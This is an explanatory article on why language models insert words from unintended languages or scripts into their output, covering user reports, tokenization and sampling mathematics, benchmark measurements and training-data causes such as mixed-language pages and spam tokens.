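# Language and script contamination in language model output, and why telling a model to avoid other languages often fails

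## What language contamination is, and how a model picks its next word

Language contamination occurs when a language model puts words or characters from an unwanted language into text that should be in one language. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Companies train them on text in many languages, and they can answer in most of these. Occasionally, though, a Chinese, Arabic, Thai or Korean word appears in the middle of an English sentence. This can happen when nobody in the conversation has used that language, and even when the user has asked for English only.

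In one much-discussed case, which began around 24 March 2026, people chatting entirely in English reported Arabic words in the middle of ChatGPT's sentences, according to AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Users Report Random Arabic Words Appearing in English Responses*. Most answers were unaffected, but some users saw the fault several times in separate conversations. Vocolife's *ChatGPT Arabic Glitches*, a summary of an AOL news story, mentions a Reddit user who found an Arabic word in a recipe list and an X user who got one while asking for help with a logo. Other people reported Armenian, Hebrew, Spanish, Chinese and Russian.

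Contamination has also appeared in comments inside program code. *ChatGPT Bugs 2026* (Mustoe, 2026) describes the model GPT-5.4 writing داخل, the Arabic for "inside", in such comments, so that "check inside the array" became "check داخل the array". Mustoe cites bug report 15358 on the code-hosting site GitHub. The Arabic word had the right meaning and was in the right place in the sentence, but it was in the wrong language.

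The cause is unknown. Mustoe writes that OpenAI has acknowledged the bug, but cites no statement from the company. Mustoe also mentions a "leading theory" about Arabic tokens lying close to English words for position, but names no one who tested it. Some users asked ChatGPT, and Vocolife quotes its reply that the word had "slipped in by mistake". That reply is not evidence of the cause, because it is also generated text and the chatbot has no log of how it chose the earlier word.

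### From part of a word to the whole answer

Contamination can be smaller than a word. Since August 2026, users have found stray foreign text at the end of ChatGPT's conversation titles. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr) collected examples in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* ("Why does ChatGPT keep putting sex and gambling ads in titles?", 2026). One Chinese title about filling in one's level of education ended in մակարդ, the Armenian word for "level" without its ending.

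Ryan_Rosztoczy1 posted a log with an odder fragment in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, wrote వ్యాఖ్యary, which joins a Telugu word for "comment" to the last three letters of the English "commentary". The English word appears a few lines earlier in the log.

Most of the Arabic reports describe a single whole word. Longer runs are easier to notice and usually make less sense. In the Codex log, the names of Chinese lottery and video sites alternate with fragments of Thai, Hindi and Gujarati where the program should have issued a command to edit a file. Another user in that thread, who works mainly in Japanese, got a clean Japanese answer up to its last question mark, followed by a string of symbols, the Armenian word for "commentary" and a phrase about winning the lottery. The same user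 saw no Chinese when an earlier Codex model did the same task, and saw it in the newer model only after the conversation had grown long.

In the most extreme cases, contamination affects the whole answer. Another post on the forum, *GPT 4.1 Mixes up languages*, is about a request for a description of at most five words in the same language as the prompt, which was English. The response mixed Kazakh, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Turkish, Chinese, English and Japanese.

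The size of the contamination matters in practice because a reader can skip one stray word in a recipe, while a stray word in program code or in a command to another program may make the code or command fail. Size also affects measurement, since a test that checks only which language an answer is mostly in will pass the recipe.

Contamination also differs in whether it changes the script, meaning the writing system, or only the language. A simple program can find Arabic in English text by looking for characters outside the Latin alphabet, but it would miss Spanish, which is also written in Latin script. Tech.co's *ChatGPT Is Acting Weird and No One Knows Why* quotes a reply from the time of a ChatGPT malfunction in February 2024 in which an English apology slides into Spanish mid-sentence: "se siente like it drifted".

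A contamination rate means little unless one knows which language intruded on which. *Observed Behavioral Patterns in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 Affecting Creative Workflows*, a user's list of complaints, includes English phrases and half-sentences inside Chinese answers. Most published measurements also concern answers in languages other than English.

Foreign text sometimes fits the sentence around it and sometimes doesn't. داخل fits its sentence, and the Armenian word for "level" goes with education, but the lottery slogans are unrelated to the text around them. 爱范儿 dates the slogans to January 2026 in Codex and February in the interface that programmers use to reach OpenAI's models. OpenAI's support staff acknowledged the problem in late July and expected a future model to fix it. 爱范儿 found that by October the slogans had almost vanished from answers and had become rarer in titles, though *Chinese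 Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026) reports a phone notification of 16 October in which three Chinese characters precede a Portuguese text about mathematics. The well-fitting words and the slogans appeared in the same company's products within months of each other, but nobody has shown that they share a cause.

### What does not count

Readers often want mixed text. An English article may quote a Russian poem or give a Chinese company's name in characters, and a lesson in Arabic has to contain Arabic. Bilingual people also switch between languages on purpose, which linguists call code-switching, and a user who writes that way may want answers in the same style. Whether a word counts as contamination therefore also depends on its context. For example, داخل is a fault in a comment about an array but correct in a vocabulary list.

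Technical terms are hard to classify. Many Chinese programmers use English terms in Chinese sentences, and an answer that does the same might seem natural to one reader and broken to another. The user who complained about English in Chinese answers included technical terms among the faults. Anyone measuring contamination has to decide which of these terms count, and two studies that use different rules will report different rates for the same model.

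In the research literature, "language confusion" means output in an unintended language, from one word to a whole answer. Some papers call contamination "unintended code-switching".

Display errors can look like contamination even when the model wrote the right text. Arabic runs from right to left, and some software handles the change of direction badly. In *Arabic in English text display of ChatGPT 4o*, a user describes an English paragraph whose whole reading order flips when it contains an Arabic word, with a quotation mark in the wrong place. AI Productivity distinguishes this older problem from the reports of March 2026, in which the Arabic should not have been there.

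Broken encoding is easier to mistake for contamination. Computers store characters as numbers called bytes, and a program that reads the bytes with the wrong table shows the wrong characters. *Codex on Windows*, a forum thread, is about this kind of garbled text in files that contain several languages. The result is often a jumble of accented letters, but it can be real Chinese. If a program stores the English word "It’s" with a curly apostrophe in UTF-8, today's standard encoding, and another program reads it as GBK, an older Chinese encoding, the screen shows "It鈥檚". The model wrote neither of those Chinese characters, so changing the prompt won't fix the error. An encoding error like this one is recognizable because the same two characters appear at every "’s", while contamination is intermittent.

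### Tokens, logits and the draw

To see how a correct English sentence can acquire one Arabic word, it helps to know how a model produces text at all.

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text that may be a word, part of a word, a single character or part of a character. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the user's text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. As 爱范儿 explains, the model receives only these numbers. Its output is also a series of numbers, which the tokenizer turns back into text.

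A model uses one vocabulary for all languages. "Inside" and داخل are entries in the same list (or short series of entries, since the tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces). Neither has a label marking it as English or Arabic. Frequent strings get their own entries. When OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in May 2024, many common Chinese words and short phrases became single tokens where the older tokenizer had split them. This helps explain the hybrid of Telugu and English in the Codex log, since the model builds words from pieces and nothing in the vocabulary requires the pieces of one word to come from one language.

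The model then writes its answer in a loop:

1. It takes all the tokens so far, meaning the instructions, the conversation and whatever it has already written of the answer, and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit.
2. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.
3. A procedure called decoding picks one token using those probabilities.
4. The program adds that token to the text, and the loop starts again.

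If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, softmax gives it the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to 1, and a token with a higher logit always gets a higher probability. Notice also that $e^{z}$ is greater than zero for any finite $z$. Softmax by itself therefore never rules a token out. At every position in every English answer, each Arabic and Thai token in the vocabulary keeps some probability, usually a minute one, unless the decoding procedure removes it.

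Decoding can be as simple as always taking the most probable token. Chatbots more often pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, which makes answers more varied. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), a note on the February 2024 malfunction, describes ordinary generation as random sampling of words based partly on probabilities. The malfunction was in the step where the model chooses the token numbers.

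In the comment from the Arabic reports, the model is choosing the word that fills the gap in "check ___ the array". This example assumes that each word is one token and that only four tokens have a serious chance. The logits below are invented.

| Candidate | Logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| inside | 9.0 | 77.4% |
| within | 7.5 | 17.3% |
| through | 6.0 | 3.9% |
| داخل | 5.0 | 1.4% |

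A procedure that always takes the top candidate writes "inside" every time, while random drawing writes داخل about once in 70 attempts. Random drawing sometimes picks an unlikely candidate even when nothing has malfunctioned. This would also explain why the fault is hard to reproduce, since the same user can send the same prompt again and get clean English.

The relative probability of two candidates depends on the gap between their logits. The Arabic word's logit is 4 points below that of "inside", so the word is $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, times as likely. If its logit rose from 5 to 7, its probability would rise from 1.4% to 9.6%. If its logit rose above that of "inside", even a procedure that always picks the top candidate would write the Arabic word. Anything that makes contamination more or less common at a given position must therefore change either the logits or how decoding uses them.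 OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* traced some of Codex's mid-sentence language switches to a bug in decoding.

Very small probabilities add up over a long answer. Say that at each position the foreign tokens together have one chance in 10,000. An answer of 1,000 tokens then has a chance of $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5%, of containing at least one. (This assumes that the risk is the same everywhere. In reality it is likely to bunch at particular positions, such as a gap where a foreign word would fit well.)

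Each slip also becomes part of the model's input. After the model writes داخل, it computes the next logits from text that includes that word. In the March reports, the sentence usually continued in English, as it does with "the array" after داخل, but the output doesn't always recover. One user in the Codex thread watched a model produce lottery phrases and then repeat the name of a command until the user restarted the server.

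### There is no setting for the output language

An answer comes out in English because English text came before it, and after English text the logits of English tokens are normally far above the rest. Each new English token then makes the next one more likely to be English as well. The loop has no setting that fixes the language, so the language of an answer depends on several hundred separate draws.

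A model receives an instruction about language as tokens, like everything else in the prompt. 爱范儿's collection of faulty titles includes an example, a title about creating a comic in which some of the title-writing model's working text had spilled into the result. The spilled text included the words "must Chinese 1-4 words", from which 爱范儿 infers that the prompt contained such a rule. Just before the spilled text was ಚಿತ್ರ, which is Kannada for "picture". The problem also occurs outside OpenAI's models. In *Issue with weird characters appearing*, a user of Google's Gemini 2.5 reports characters from random languages despite an explicit instruction to answer in English. Mustoe recommends this kind of instruction against the Arabic words, but concedes later on the same page that it will not fix the Arabic bug.

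The arithmetic is consistent with both parts of that advice. Suppose an instruction to write only English lowers the logit of داخل in the example by another 4 points, from 5 to 1. Its probability falls from about 1 in 70 to about 1 in 3,800, which is much lower but still not zero.

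## How often models slip, and how it is measured

Published contamination rates range from zero to nearly 100% of answers. This is partly because models differ a lot, and partly because tests differ in what they count as an error, how long the answers are, and which language the answers should be in.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) contains the first systematic measurements of stray lines and words. The researchers worked at Cohere, which makes several of the models they tested. Their Language Confusion Benchmark covers 15 languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese.

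The benchmark has 2,600 monolingual prompts, where the user writes in one language and implicitly expects an answer in the same one. Another 4,500 are cross-lingual, where the user writes in English and asks for an answer in one of the other 14 languages, for example by ending with "Reply in Turkish". The team removed prompts that call for code, equations, lists or one-word answers because programs that identify languages do badly on such text.

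To score an answer, the benchmark splits it into lines and runs fastText, a language identification program, on every line of more than four words. A single line in the wrong language fails the whole answer. If $R$ is the set of all answers and $E_L$ the set of answers with at least one bad line, the line-level pass rate is

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}$$

Single words are harder, because no available program identified their language reliably enough. Marchisio and colleagues fell back on two rules. In Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian answers, they look for lower-case English dictionary words. In languages with Latin script, they look for any character from outside that script. With $E_W$ as the set of answers that break the rule for their language, the word-level pass rate is

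$$\text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

These rules miss some errors. A Chinese word in an Arabic answer passes the word check, and so does a Spanish word in an English answer. WPR also excludes answers that have a line in the wrong language, so a model that usually answers in the wrong language can still get a high WPR. If 99 of 100 answers to Arabic prompts are in English and the last is entirely in Arabic, LPR is 1% and WPR is 100%. The benchmark therefore also reports the harmonic mean of the two, which is about 2% here.

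Here are the average pass rates for some of the models. The word-level columns cover only the six languages with non-Latin scripts.

| Model | LPR, monolingual | LPR, cross-lingual | WPR, monolingual | WPR, cross-lingual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0% | 30.3% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0% | 81.4% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0% | 69.0% | 73.7% | 68.2% |
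| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3% | 95.4% | 99.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% | 99.7% | 98.1% |

Llama 3's main problem was answering in English. Not one of its answers to Korean prompts was in Korean throughout, while Llama 3.1 passed on every Korean prompt. A contamination rate therefore belongs to one version of a model and can't safely be carried over to the next. Harder requests also made things worse. GPT-4o passed 97.4% of the simplest cross-lingual prompts but only 82.1% of the complex ones, and prompt length by itself showed no clear effect. (The team also found more confusion at high sampling temperatures and less when the prompt included worked examples.)

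Researchers still use the benchmark. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) reports line-level pass rates on it. *TLPO* (2026), a study of a retraining method, uses the benchmark's monolingual and cross-lingual prompts among several tests. It scores stray English under two rules, one that treats English as neutral and a stricter one that counts any unwanted English as an error.

The score also depends on the unit being counted. Across the cross-lingual prompts, 53.4% of Llama 3's lines were in the right language, but only 30.3% of its answers were in the right language on every line. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) averages the error separately over tokens, lines and whole responses. If an English answer is a single paragraph of 200 words and one of them is Arabic, the token-level error is about half a percent. A language identifier would almost certainly label both the line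 and the response as English, making the other two errors zero. A test that fails any answer containing a character from the wrong script would fail this one.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, wanted a score that reflects how mixed an answer is. Their Language Confusion Entropy starts from the share $p_i$ of each language $i$ that a detector finds among the lines or words of the output. With $A$ as the set of expected languages and $B$ as the set of unexpected ones, it is

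$$H_C = -\Big[\sum_{i \in A} (1-p_i) \log p_i + \sum_{j \in B} p_j \log p_j\Big]$$

If a user wanted German, an answer that is 90% German and 10% Spanish scores 0.24 with natural logarithms. If the other 10% is split evenly between Spanish and French, the score rises to 0.31. The line-level score mostly agrees with the line-level pass rate (the rank correlation is −0.83, negative because higher entropy is worse). The formula fails when an answer is entirely in one wrong language. The expected language's share is then zero, which has no logarithm, and leaving that term out gives a score of 0, the same as for a perfect answer.

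### Counting characters from the wrong script

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, decided against using the 2024 benchmark in *Language Confusion Gate*. They object that some of its prompts call for mixed language, so a good answer can fail, and that its language detector sometimes makes mistakes. They don't count how often either problem occurs, but even a few wrongly failed answers would matter for the best models. If a model passes 99% of the time and the detector wrongly fails one answer in 200, half of that model's recorded failures are false alarms.

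In the FLORES-NO-LATIN test, models translate from English into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. The sentences come from FLORES+, a collection of sentences with reference translations. The test includes only sentences whose reference translation contains no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the model's version is treated as a mistake. It also checks for Chinese and Japanese characters, which rarely belong in these languages. The error rate is the share of answers with at least one wrong character.

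These are the October 2025 results for five leading models:

| Model | Answers with Chinese or Japanese characters | Answers with Latin letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.27% | 5.07% |

The percentages in the team's full list of 14 models are all close to multiples of 1/2,820, so the test probably had about 2,800 translations. If so, Gemini's 0.04% is one translation and GPT-5-Chat's 0.57% is sixteen, while Claude's true rate could be as high as about 0.1% despite its score of zero. The gap between Qwen3-235B and the others is far too large to be due to chance.

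Newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 4, have replaced the ones in the table, but their rates are not necessarily lower. DeepSeek's March 2025 model put Chinese or Japanese characters into 0.14% of its translations, and the later v3.1 did so in 0.67%. Size doesn't reliably predict the rate either. The small GPT-5-mini had a rate of 0.04%, well below GPT-5-Chat's.

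A conference poster by Zhang and colleagues gives examples of these errors. GPT-5-Chat left 加工, Chinese for "processing", in a Thai sentence. Claude Sonnet 4 put the English word "with" into a Hebrew one. Qwen3-235B wrote the first two syllables of the Korean name for the North Atlantic in Chinese characters. As with داخل in the code comments, the meaning is right each time. But 加工 and "with" both appear in the text being translated, so the models seem to have copied them. Because a translation test puts foreign words in the prompt, it may produce more slips than an ordinary question would.

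The Latin count may also include false alarms. A human translator may spell a foreign name in Hebrew letters where a model keeps the original spelling, and many readers would accept either spelling.

Which of two models slips more often can depend on the test. On the translations, Llama-3.1-8B produced Chinese or Japanese characters in 3.0% of answers and Qwen3-30B in 1.0%. On INCLUDE, a set of knowledge and reasoning questions in Arabic, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Vietnamese, Llama's rate was 0.87% and Qwen's was 2.21%. The two tests differ in both task and languages, so it isn't clear which caused the reversal.

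Other groups count in much the same way. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) defines its rate as the share of responses with any content in a given unwanted language. *SASFT* (2025) gave five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families questions in six languages, and looked for Chinese in answers that called for none. Unwanted Chinese appeared in all three families, most often in Thai and Arabic answers.

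### Rates in English answers

The headline rates above mostly measure foreign text in non-English answers. There is much less evidence on how often someone who writes to a chatbot in English gets a stray word from another language, such as Arabic, in the reply.

The 2024 benchmark includes a few hundred English prompts. Between 98.5% and 100% of the answers passed the line check, depending on the model, and 99.7% to 100% of those that passed contained no character from outside the Latin script. These rates are close to perfect, but they cover only short answers, because Marchisio and colleagues stopped each one at 100 tokens, or about one paragraph. A few of the non-Latin characters may also have been legitimate, for example in a foreign name.

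In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave models 500 mathematics problems, each in a Chinese and an English version, and counted switches between the two languages. This allows a direct comparison of the two directions. The count leaves out formulas but includes the reasoning trace, the working text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer.

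| Model | Chinese problems with some English | English problems with some Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.4% |

QwQ-32B-Preview was over a hundred times as likely to switch languages on the Chinese problems as on the English ones, so the 77.4% figure would greatly overstate the rate for English users. The comparison covers only mathematics, and it counts only Chinese and English, so it misses the Arabic, Armenian and Thai that users have reported.

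Companies have described models switching out of English without giving a rate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing published in February 2026, says that early versions sometimes switched to Russian, Spanish, Arabic or other languages when prompts were entirely in English. In one example, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian. The card says this happened "in some environments", which is too vague to estimate a rate from.

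Foreign text in the prompt can push the rate far higher. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) reports tests of five models on factual questions, each preceded by an irrelevant sentence in another language. When that sentence was in Hindi, 58% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers switched to Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The other four models instead declined to answer more often.

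That experiment also shows how contamination can distort other measurements. An automatic scorer that compares answers with a key counts the Devanagari answers as false. Manual review covered 148 switched answers to questions that the model had got right without the Hindi sentence, and found that 120 were still right. Correcting for this lowered the apparent rate of false answers from 71% to 47%.

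### Why longer texts are worse

A rate per answer means little without the length of the answer. The earlier calculation, with one chance in 10,000 at each position, works for any chance $e$ per token and any length of $n$ tokens. If the tokens are independent, the probability of at least one contaminated token is

$$P = 1-(1-e)^n$$

The rate of one in 10,000 was only an illustration. In Li and colleagues' data, QwQ-32B-Preview switched language about once per 150,000 tokens on the English problems, which is closer to a real value for English. The table compares that with a round figure of one in 100,000, or $e = 0.00001$.

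| Length of text | One in 100,000 | One in 150,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 tokens | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| 100,000 tokens | 63% | 49% |

If a model produces one stray word per 100,000 tokens, a person who asks for short answers might not see one for months, while someone who has the model write book-length documents would find one in most of them. A service that produces a million answers of 1,000 tokens each day would send out about 10,000 with a stray word.

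The formula also helps compare tests that use outputs of different lengths. In the 2024 benchmark, the worst English result for wrong-script characters was a failure rate of 0.3% on 100-token answers, which corresponds to 3% at 1,000 tokens. GPT-5-Chat's rate of 0.57% is per translated sentence. If each sentence is 50 tokens long, the model would put Chinese or Japanese characters into about 11% of 1,000-token texts in the same target languages.

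Real slips, however, don't seem to be independent. QwQ-32B-Preview's averages imply about 3,000 tokens per English problem. At that length, the formula predicts a switch in 2% of answers, but the measured figure was 0.6%, or three answers out of 500. Those three contained roughly ten switches between them. Part of the gap arises because a move into Chinese and back counts as two switches. The rest suggests that slips bunch together, which, for the same average rate per token, means fewer contaminated answers with more foreign text in each.

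## How training data makes foreign words likely

A language model learns from text which tokens should get high logits. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it predicts each token from the ones before it in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Either stage can make a foreign word a likely continuation of an English sentence.

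### Mixed text in pretraining

Many web pages contain more than one language. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the documents in a large collection of Chinese educational web pages also contained English. In a similar English collection, only 0.4% of documents also contained Chinese.

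In the English pages, the Chinese was most often a gloss in brackets, as in "Spring Couplet (贴春联)". Sometimes it replaced the English, as in a classroom exercise that lists "related words, such as 剃须刀、字典、镜子", meaning razor, dictionary and mirror. A model learns from the glosses that Chinese may follow an opening bracket, and from the replacements that Chinese can appear directly in an English sentence, as داخل did in the code comments. In the Chinese pages, replacement was more common than glossing, largely because writers use English names such as "Microsoft".

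This imbalance is in the same direction as the one Li and colleagues found in models' answers to mathematics problems. This match is consistent with training data being a cause, but it's weak evidence because those models had different training data.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched 240 billion tokens of English, German, Spanish and French web text. About 2% of it combined English with one of the other languages. They sorted these documents into three groups:

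- 72% mixed languages within related text, for example in forum discussions, product reviews and articles with foreign quotations.
- 14% were parallel translations, such as bilingual dictionaries, thesis abstracts and Airbnb listings.
- 14% combined unrelated text, such as an article and a website's standard notices.

In one document from the last group, an English passage about forest fires is followed immediately by "Vous devez avoir la dernière version de Flash Player installée", a notice that the reader must have the latest version of Flash Player installed. A model trained on enough pages like this learns that unrelated French can follow English. The 2% figure probably excludes many pages with only one or two foreign words, because the search identified the language of each sentence as a whole.

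Program code often mixes languages too. The keywords of most programming languages are English, while many programmers write comments in their own language. This might be related to the Arabic words in GPT-5.4's code comments, but nobody has tested whether it is.

Bilingual text can enter training data without developers adding it on purpose. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) studied the training data for Google's PaLM model, half of which came from social media conversations, and calls this unintended intake "incidental bilingualism". *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes a training run with no deliberately added translations. The data still contained matching sentences across languages, at rates from 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish.

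Shao and colleagues found that small models translated worse when trained without the mixed documents. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the parallel translations raised it to 20.2, while restoring only the documents that mix languages within related text raised it to 12.4. For these European languages, developers could apparently drop most mixed text and still have a model that translates well, as long as they kept the parallel translations.

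Wang and colleagues found a larger drop in performance for Chinese. They trained a model on 60 billion English tokens and 600 million Chinese ones. When they replaced the mixed documents with unmixed ones, the model became much worse at predicting Chinese text, with perplexity rising from about 41 to 66 (lower is better). The two results may differ because Chinese made up only 1% of this training data, while Shao and colleagues used equal amounts of each language. Neither experiment measured contamination, so it isn't known how much cleaner data would reduce it.

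Some researchers add mixed text to help a model apply what it learns in one language to another. The survey *A Two-Way Street* (2026) lists several such methods and notes that the evidence for them is not all positive. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English, Dutch and Chinese text that another language model had altered to switch between languages. The models' internal representations of sentences with the same meaning became more alike across languages, especially between languages with different scripts, and this persisted after further training on unmixed text. A developer who wants a good multilingual model therefore has a reason to keep mixed text, and perhaps to add more.

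### Why training adds no penalty for the wrong language

Pretraining scores each prediction with a number called the loss. If the next token in the training text is $c$, and the model gave it probability $p_c$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_c$$

The formula contains only the probability of the correct token. It doesn't matter how the model divided the remaining probability among the others.

In the "check ___ the array" example, "inside" had a probability of 77.4%, "within" 17.3% and داخل 1.4%. If the training text has "inside", the loss is $-\ln 0.774$, or about 0.26. The loss would be the same if "within" had 1.4% and داخل had 17.3%.

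Training does lower the logits of wrong tokens. The size of the push comes from the derivative of the loss, which for any wrong token $i$ is simply its probability:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i$$

The push on "within" is therefore 0.173 and the push on داخل is 0.014. Training pushes "within" down about twelve times as hard as the Arabic word, even though "within" is good English here. Training adds no extra penalty when a wrong token is also in the wrong language. If the training text has داخل in this position, training raises that word's logit.

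The best a model can do under this loss is to match the data. Suppose that after a certain stretch of text, a share $q$ of the training examples continue with a foreign word, and the model gives foreign words a total probability of $p$. The part of the average loss that depends on $p$ is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. If one example in 1,000 continues in Arabic, a model that gives Arabic a probability of 0.1% does better than one that gives it almost none. The share depends on the preceding text, of course. It will be high on a bilingual forum page and very low in the middle of an English novel.

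In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to disfavour mixed-language text during pretraining. They took saved versions of two open model families, SmolLM2 and OLMo2, from successive points in pretraining and measured each version's average loss on answers written entirely in Korean and on answers that mixed Korean with other languages. If a model were learning to avoid mixing, its loss on the mixed answers should have stayed relatively high while its loss on the Korean ones fell.

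Instead, both fell steadily. The gap between them did not widen in OLMo2, even in the larger version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Lee and colleagues conclude that the models fail to distinguish monolingual from mixed text.

That conclusion seems too strong. Almost any text becomes easier to predict as a model learns, so a falling loss on mixed answers is unsurprising. A constant gap can also amount to a strong preference over a whole answer, because the loss is an average per token. If the losses of two 100-token answers differ by 0.1 per token, the model assigns one answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the probability of the other. The result does support the narrower claim that the preference for pure Korean did not grow during pretraining.

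The mixed text was also artificial. The researchers put machine-translated English or Chinese words at random positions in Korean sentences, whereas models tend to insert a foreign word where it fits. The experiment has no English answers, so it can't show how strongly these models disfavour Korean words in English answers.

Lee and colleagues suspect that contamination occurs because training lacks an explicit penalty for using the wrong language. In their tests, fine-tuning with such a penalty nearly eliminated contamination, but so did ordinary fine-tuning on all-Korean answers, which doesn't include the penalty. This suggests that the choice of training examples matters at least as much as the loss function.

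### Spam in the vocabulary

The lottery slogans in Codex need a different explanation from داخل, since they don't fit the sentence at all. One suggestion is that they became single tokens in the vocabulary, which developers build from a sample of text before pretraining. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new entry. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it was very common in the sample, as these slogans may have been, since spam is very common on the web.

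In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Six experts labelled every Chinese token of more than two characters and judged 773 of them, or 46.6%, to be "polluted". Of these, 459 concerned online gambling and 219 concerned pornography.

The 46.6% is a share of about 1,660 long Chinese tokens, not of the whole vocabulary or the training text. The definition of "polluted" is also broad and includes "uncommon" and "useless" phrases such as "watch online" and "free video". But the same study found far fewer polluted tokens in other vocabularies, with 48 in Alibaba's Qwen models, 17 in DeepSeek's and none in the vocabulary OpenAI used for GPT-4.

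GPT-5 has the same vocabulary as GPT-4o, according to the study. When the programmer Simon Willison updated a token-counting tool for the newer models, OpenAI had not confirmed whether GPT-6 shares it.

The researchers then asked OpenAI's models to explain and repeat these tokens. The table compares the success rates with those for normal Chinese tokens.

| Model | Explained, normal | Explained, polluted | Repeated, normal | Repeated, polluted |
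| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | 91.4% | 39.7% | 92.6% | 36.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo uses the older vocabulary, which splits these phrases into shorter, more common pieces, and it repeated every phrase. So the long tokens, rather than the phrases themselves, seem to cause the problem.

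The reason the newer models handle these tokens badly is less certain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume that the spam was common in the pretraining data but largely absent from later training. The model would then have learned that spam phrases go together without learning what they mean. As a brief check, they looked at one news page in a public web collection. The article was normal, but spam was concentrated at the top and bottom of the page, and one gambling token, 大发快三, appeared 67 times. One page cannot establish that such spam caused the models' failures. The researchers also estimate that pages related to one Japanese porn actress's name made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. OpenAI has not published that data, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

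The study lists 天天中彩票, roughly "win the lottery every day", among its gambling tokens, and the same string recurs in the Codex log that Ryan_Rosztoczy1 posted in February 2026. Other users in that thread found it in output from GPT-5.2-Chat. A developer also reported it in GPT-5.4 output in *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*. The developer's program was supposed to update a record with an insurance company's name, but the model surrounded the name with Chinese and Thai advertising.

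This makes it very likely that the phrases come from Chinese gambling spam in OpenAI's training data, but it doesn't explain why the models write them. In the Tsinghua experiments, the researchers put the polluted token into the prompt, whereas the Codex users hadn't typed any such token. A model should have trouble explaining or repeating a poorly learned token, but that gives no reason to expect the model to produce it unprompted.

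Training lowers a wrong token's logit in proportion to the token's probability, so the logit of a token that is already very unlikely hardly changes. That logit could then remain too high in situations that training rarely covered. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require access to the logits of OpenAI's models.

The slogans mostly appear where the model should call a tool (another program it can run). In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a user had asked GPT-5.2-Chat to call a tool while a setting limited the number of tool calls to zero. After removing this setting and one other, the user could not reproduce the fault. This is weak evidence because the fault is intermittent, but it suggests that the phrases may come from spam in the training data, with something about tool calls triggering them. In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, similar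 words follow what look like internal status fields at the end of an otherwise normal report.

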